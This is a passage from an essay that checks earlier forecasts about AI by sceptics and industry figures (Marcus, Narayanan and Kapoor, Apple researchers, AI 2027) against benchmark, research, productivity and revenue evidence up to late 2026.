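| Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024: capability is no longer the barrier to adoption | Better models change little by themselves | Few profit effects, but much more use | Partly held |
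| Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2024: models copy reasoning steps, and more training won't easily fix it | Continued failure on unfamiliar mathematics | Success on research problems | Failed |
| Shojaee and colleagues, 2025: reasoning models may face "fundamental barriers" | Little progress on harder problems | Rapid progress | Failed |
| AI 2027, 2025: month-long software tasks by late 2026, and faster AI research | Both visible by now | Task length behind, research speed ahead | Partly held |

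### School problems with new numbers

Mirzadeh and colleagues took 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular benchmark that may have been in models' training data, and turned them into templates. They generated 50 versions of each problem with new names and numbers, and tested 25 models. Average scores fell on the new versions, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names did, although GPT-4o's drop was negligible.

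GSM-Symbolic reports a test that added a clause to maths problems that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. Small kiwis still count, so the answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted five and answered 185. Clauses like this cut accuracy by up to 65%. Several models still did poorly when the prompt included eight worked versions of the same question, though some weaker models improved a great deal.

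Part of this evidence has since weakened. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. There were few original problems. A model that gets 80 out of 100 right has a margin of error of about eight points on that score alone, so a drop of a few points could be chance. They also found that the new versions contained larger numbers on average, which Mirzadeh and colleagues had denied. For five of the eight models, the drop was no longer significant under any of the four alternative prompts they tried, two of which asked for Python code.

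Długosz and colleagues did not retest OpenAI's models or the effect of irrelevant clauses. The kiwi problem therefore remains good evidence that models of 2024 were easy to distract, but it is weak evidence about current ones.

### Puzzles with long solutions

Shojaee and colleagues wanted problems they could make harder without changing the rules. One they chose was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

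"The Illusion of Thinking", a 2025 paper from Apple, tested reasoning models, which write out long intermediate text before they answer, on the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles. Every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain puzzle size. Close to that size, the models also wrote less, although they had room to write more. Putting the Tower of Hanoi algorithm in the prompt did not help, which is surprising because the models then only had to follow instructions.

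*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by Anthropic's Claude Opus, identified a serious mistake in how Shojaee and colleagues scored the River Crossing puzzle. In this puzzle, pairs of people cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. Six or more pairs cannot all cross if the boat holds three, but Shojaee and colleagues had counted such cases as failures by the model. Lawsen also asked four models for a short program that would print the 32,767-move solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. They mostly succeeded, though Lawsen admits there were too few trials for a firm result.

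The reply doesn't explain everything. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed River Crossing with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves. By Lawsen's arithmetic, the models had space to write out the moves for 12 or 13 disks, yet most failed before reaching nine. A program that solves the Tower of Hanoi is a textbook exercise, so a model can produce it from memory.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues repeated both puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). When they used only solvable versions of River Crossing, the model solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work. On the Tower of Hanoi it still failed at about eight disks, even when they asked for only a few moves at a time.

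The Apple researchers found a real weakness in models' ability to carry out long procedures exactly. Even tiny error rates can cause it. If a model gets each token right 99.99% of the time and its errors are independent, it will write 10,000 tokens without a mistake only about 37% of the time. This is a good reason to let a model run code, but it isn't evidence of a general barrier to reasoning.

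### FrontierMath

Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of unpublished problems, is a much harder test of the Apple papers' conclusions. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, professional mathematicians wrote the 50 original problems, which can take experts weeks to solve. The best model solved about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. GPT-5 Pro later reached 13%, and GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 of the 48 problems used for testing, or 31%, as The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model* reported. GPT-5.4 Pro then scored 38%.

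In June 2026 Epoch AI replaced the set after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The corrected Tier 4 has 43 problems. On it, GPT-5.5 scored about 75% and Claude Fable 5 scored 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% in September. By then AI had solved every problem in the tier at least once, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, as the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位) reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026).

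The correction means that the jump from 5% to 97.6% exaggerates the improvement, since errors in the test may have caused some early failures. But scores still rose steeply within each version of the test.

Leaked answers are a more serious worry, because OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has the solutions to many of its problems. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the 28 Tier 4 problems that OpenAI could see and 55% of the 20 that it could not. The samples are small and the difference could be chance, but cheating would be expected to produce the opposite pattern. Anthropic, which did not have OpenAI's access, also scored 88% with Fable 5.

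OpenAI's models have also proved new results. Before releasing Astra, the company announced that an internal version had settled or advanced ten open problems, using roughly $2,000 of computing. A program had checked each proof in Lean. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that a formal proof can pass such a check without establishing what the announcement claims. He also quotes an OpenAI researcher who said that the company had tried other major problems without success.

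Both Apple papers described the models of their day, and neither predicted a FrontierMath score. Both papers' forecasts still fail, because the successors to those models were solving unpublished research problems two years later. That should not have happened if the earlier models could only copy familiar steps and neither examples nor fine-tuning would easily change that. The papers' narrower findings, about distracting clauses and very long procedures, need new tests with the original puzzles. FrontierMath can't settle them, partly because models may use tools on it.

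### Marcus on scaling

In March 2022 Marcus wrote that "we may already be running into scaling limits". He cited studies in which models larger than GPT-3 had begun to falter on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. Industry leaders mocked him. Altman asked for "the confidence of a mediocre deep learning skeptic", as Marcus recalled in Fortune (2025). Yann LeCun of Meta also mocked him, although by 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor listed LeCun among the researchers who made the case for scepticism.

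GPT-4 came out a year after the essay and did far better than GPT-3.5 on most exams. OpenAI disclosed little about the model, so outsiders can't say exactly how much of the gain came from scale. But the base version did as well as the final one on multiple-choice questions, which suggests that most of the gain came from pretraining and that returns to scale had not yet diminished much.

Marcus now says the essay was about the limits of "pure scaling", and he told Communications of the ACM that it explained why scaling would not lead to AGI. That position has more support. *Is AI progress slowing down?*, by Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor, describes late 2024 reports in The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all had trouble with their next models. Much of the later progress came from reinforcement learning and tools. However, the word "already" in the 2022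 essay makes it a claim about that year, and that claim was wrong.

Marcus did better with the essay's argument that AI should combine neural networks with the explicit rules and variables of ordinary programming. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he attributes much of the recent advance to code interpreters, verification and other symbolic tools. This is partly fair, since an agent that runs Python is using symbols in his sense. But he had complained that deep learning researchers wanted intelligence to emerge from data, and the part of the agent that decides what code to write is still a neural network trained on data.

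### Narayanan and Kapoor on scaling

Narayanan and Kapoor, who were more careful, pointed out that scaling laws predict a fall in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word. Users care about what a model can do, and no law predicts which new abilities will appear at a given size. They also thought that developers were running short of good text. They estimated that the usable speech in YouTube's 150 billion minutes of video comes to much less than the 15 trillion tokens already used for Llama 3.

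In "AI Scaling Myths" (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor concluded that there was "virtually no chance that scaling alone will lead to AGI". Nobody can score this forecast, because people disagree about what AGI is and no leading developer relied on scaling alone. They also wrote that perhaps a factor of a hundred of further scaling remained, or perhaps none, which is compatible with any result. They leaned towards the view that models can't do much beyond what is in their training data. Part of their reason was that models did poorly on tests of learning new skills, and the ARC-AGI-3 scores of 2026 have weakened that reason.

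The post said that models might improve through self-play, as DeepMind's AlphaZero had, in areas such as programming, but that such areas would be the exception. That remark looks better now than the post's main conclusion. Training on checkable tasks works in a similar way, and its results have been clearest in mathematics and programming.

### Time horizons and the capability index

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, measures AI progress by timing skilled people on software tasks and then giving models the same tasks. Its main measure is the task length, in human working time, at which a model has a 50% chance of success. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) gives lengths of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The length doubled about every five months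 between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

METR's staff are more cautious about their chart than many people who share it. Their range for Opus 4.6 is wide, from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of their hardest tasks. David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." METR puts Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

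Marcus objects that succeeding half the time is a low bar. METR fits an S-shaped curve to each model's results, which in simplified form is:

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success and 27 minutes for 80%. Those two points imply a β of about 0.58, so the model would succeed 95% of the time on tasks of about two minutes. For Mythos, 16 hours at 50% and about 4 hours at 80% imply 95% success at about 50 minutes. Marcus is right that the tasks a model can do reliably are far shorter than the 50% figure, but their length seems to have increased too.

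The tasks are a bigger problem. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that they are contrived and that METR timed a small, biased sample of people. METR acknowledges much of the first point. A program has to be able to score every task, no task involves working with anyone else, and few penalise a mistake severely.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks, so it doesn't depend on those timings. Epoch AI puts GPT-4 at about 126 and GPT-5 at 150. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports an Epoch score of 166 for Astra. Scores rose by roughly 10 points a year between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and have risen by roughly 15 a year since. The index inherits the faults of its benchmarks, and a point has no natural meaning, but it shows no sign of the slowdown that many sceptics expected. Progress is uneven, though, with Astra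 ahead on mathematics and Claude Fable 5.1 ahead on software.

### Results inside AI companies

Sceptics' best current evidence comes from ordinary work rather than benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam uses figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. He calculates that models succeed 80% of the time on real research tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on benchmarks are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

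Naam had to adjust OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Some of the gap also comes from how task length is measured. METR times skilled programmers who are new to the project, and an expert who knows it may be up to ten times faster, so a three-hour task for METR might count as 20 minutes at OpenAI. The remaining three- to fourfold gap is hard to explain unless real work is messier than the tests.

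METR found similar limits in an experiment on cost. Volunteers have been competing to shorten the time it takes to train a small language model, and METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 on each 1% improvement. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 per attempt at the same task. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that GPT-5.5 gained only about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while the apparent gains from the older GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were noise.

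In November 2026 METR published evidence that AI is speeding up AI research. After working inside Anthropic from August to October, it estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times for this speed-up. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, mostly as an assistant to researchers, but considered this figure very uncertain.

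Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR thought most useful, so readers have to trust METR's judgement. METR also warned that the index behind the estimate measures tasks that are easy to check, and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. METR says it is confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, but outsiders can't settle the disagreement while the evidence is secret.

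The estimate surprised people who take rapid progress seriously. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

### Fabricated facts and citations

Marcus's 2022 point about truthfulness has held up better than his point about returns. Models still invent facts, though how often depends heavily on whether they are allowed to decline to answer. OpenAI's 2025 paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate* compares two of its smaller models on short, difficult factual questions. o4-mini was right 24% of the time and wrong 75% of the time. GPT-5-thinking-mini was right 22% of the time but wrong only 26%, because it declined to answer about half the questions. Most benchmarks would rank o4-mini higher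 because they give no credit for declining to answer.

The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court cases in which someone relied on material invented by AI, usually a false citation. It had passed 500 cases by November 2025. The database shows that the problem persisted through three years of better models and that many users still don't check what AI gives them. The count isn't an error rate, because it rises as more lawyers use chatbots and more judges check citations, even if each new model makes fewer mistakes.

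### Productivity and adoption

Sceptics often cite a METR trial from early 2025. METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers and randomly assigned each of 246 tasks to be done with or without access to AI. The developers took 19% longer when allowed to use AI. They had expected it to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still thought it had saved 20%. The trial is strong evidence that people misjudge how much AI helps them, but it covered only a few experts working on projects they knew very well.

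By contrast, in a follow-up published in February 2026, METR estimated that developers from the original trial now took 18% less time with AI, with a range from 38% less to 9% more. Many developers would not submit tasks that they might have to do without AI, which made the experiment hard to run and probably excluded the tasks on which AI helped most. Citing the original 19% slowdown without its date repeats the mistake that Bowman described in 2021.

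Faster work doesn't always lead to more useful products. In September 2026 a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, summarized by MIT Sloan, found that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. McKinsey's August survey found that the share of companies reporting any effect from AI on operating profit was flat at 37%, although more large companies had expanded their use of agents. The Census Bureau asks a broader question about AI use, and the share of American firms answering yes rose from 18% to 22% in eight months.

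These figures fit Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 claim that "capability is no longer the barrier to adoption", but capability probably was the barrier for mathematicians who began using AI in 2026. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, 4% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged the use of AI in April 2026. By August, 25% did, and 6% credited it with a substantial contribution to the research. Some of the rise may be due to better disclosure, but the models had also just become much better at research mathematics.

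The popular claim that 95% of AI pilots fail is weakly supported. It comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a 2025 report from MIT's Project NANDA, which drew on interviews at 52 organizations, 153 survey responses and a review of public AI projects. The report found that 60% of organizations had evaluated a custom AI tool, 20% had piloted one and 5% had put one into production with a lasting benefit. The 95% therefore includes organizations that never ran a pilot, and a quarter of those that did run one succeeded. About 40% of organizations reported deploying general chatbots such as ChatGPT. The report may well be right that custom projects often disappoint, but critics who repeat the 95% figure are overstating the evidence, as they accuse AI companies of doing.

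### Revenue without a crash

In 2018 Marcus warned only that hype could bring an AI winter, so growth can't refute his claim. By late 2026 there was no sign of one. Sherwood News reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025, and The Business Times put it above $40 billion in August 2026. Reuters, citing one source, put Anthropic's above $65 billion at the end of July. Annualized revenue projects a recent month's or quarter's revenue over a full year, so it overstates what a growing company has collected.

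Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital investment for 2026, up from $410 billion the year before, according to Financial Times figures reported by Tom's Hardware. Revenue shows that customers want the product, but not that sales will cover these costs. The usefulness of language models is also poor evidence against a financial crash, because investors can lose fortunes on a technology that works. Many people who bought British railway shares in the 1840s did, and trains still use some of the lines. A crash would therefore be poor evidence that language models are useless.

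### Forecasts from the industry

In 2016 Hinton called it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. When Marcus wrote his essay in 2022, the consensus was that radiology was harder than it had looked, and he noted that AI had not replaced a single radiologist. Hinton had predicted better reading of scans, which is different from replacing radiologists, but following his advice to stop training them would have caused a shortage.

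The forecast in Altman's 2021 essay "Moore's Law for Everything" has held up better. He expected that within a few years, computers that could think would read legal documents and give medical advice. Marcus quoted this as an example of hype and answered, "Maybe, but maybe not." People now use chatbots for both purposes every day. Whether the chatbots can think depends on what Altman meant by "think".

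AI 2027 was more specific than either of them. By Naam's account, the original 2025 scenario had AI completing, by about now, software tasks that take people months. METR's last usable reading was 16 hours or more, and even an optimistic estimate based on Anthropic's figures gives only 30 to 40 hours. Mowshowitz, however, argues that METR's estimate of faster research at Anthropic puts events several months ahead of the scenario. Its authors have since updated their forecasts. The original was wrong about task length and possibly right about the pace of research, and it deserves credit for being detailed enough to check.

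Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made a safer prediction when the company launched Astra in September 2026. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes him as predicting that people will look back and decide AGI was created "about this time", and that "it might be about this model". He gave no test that the model would have to pass, so neither he nor his critics can be proved wrong.
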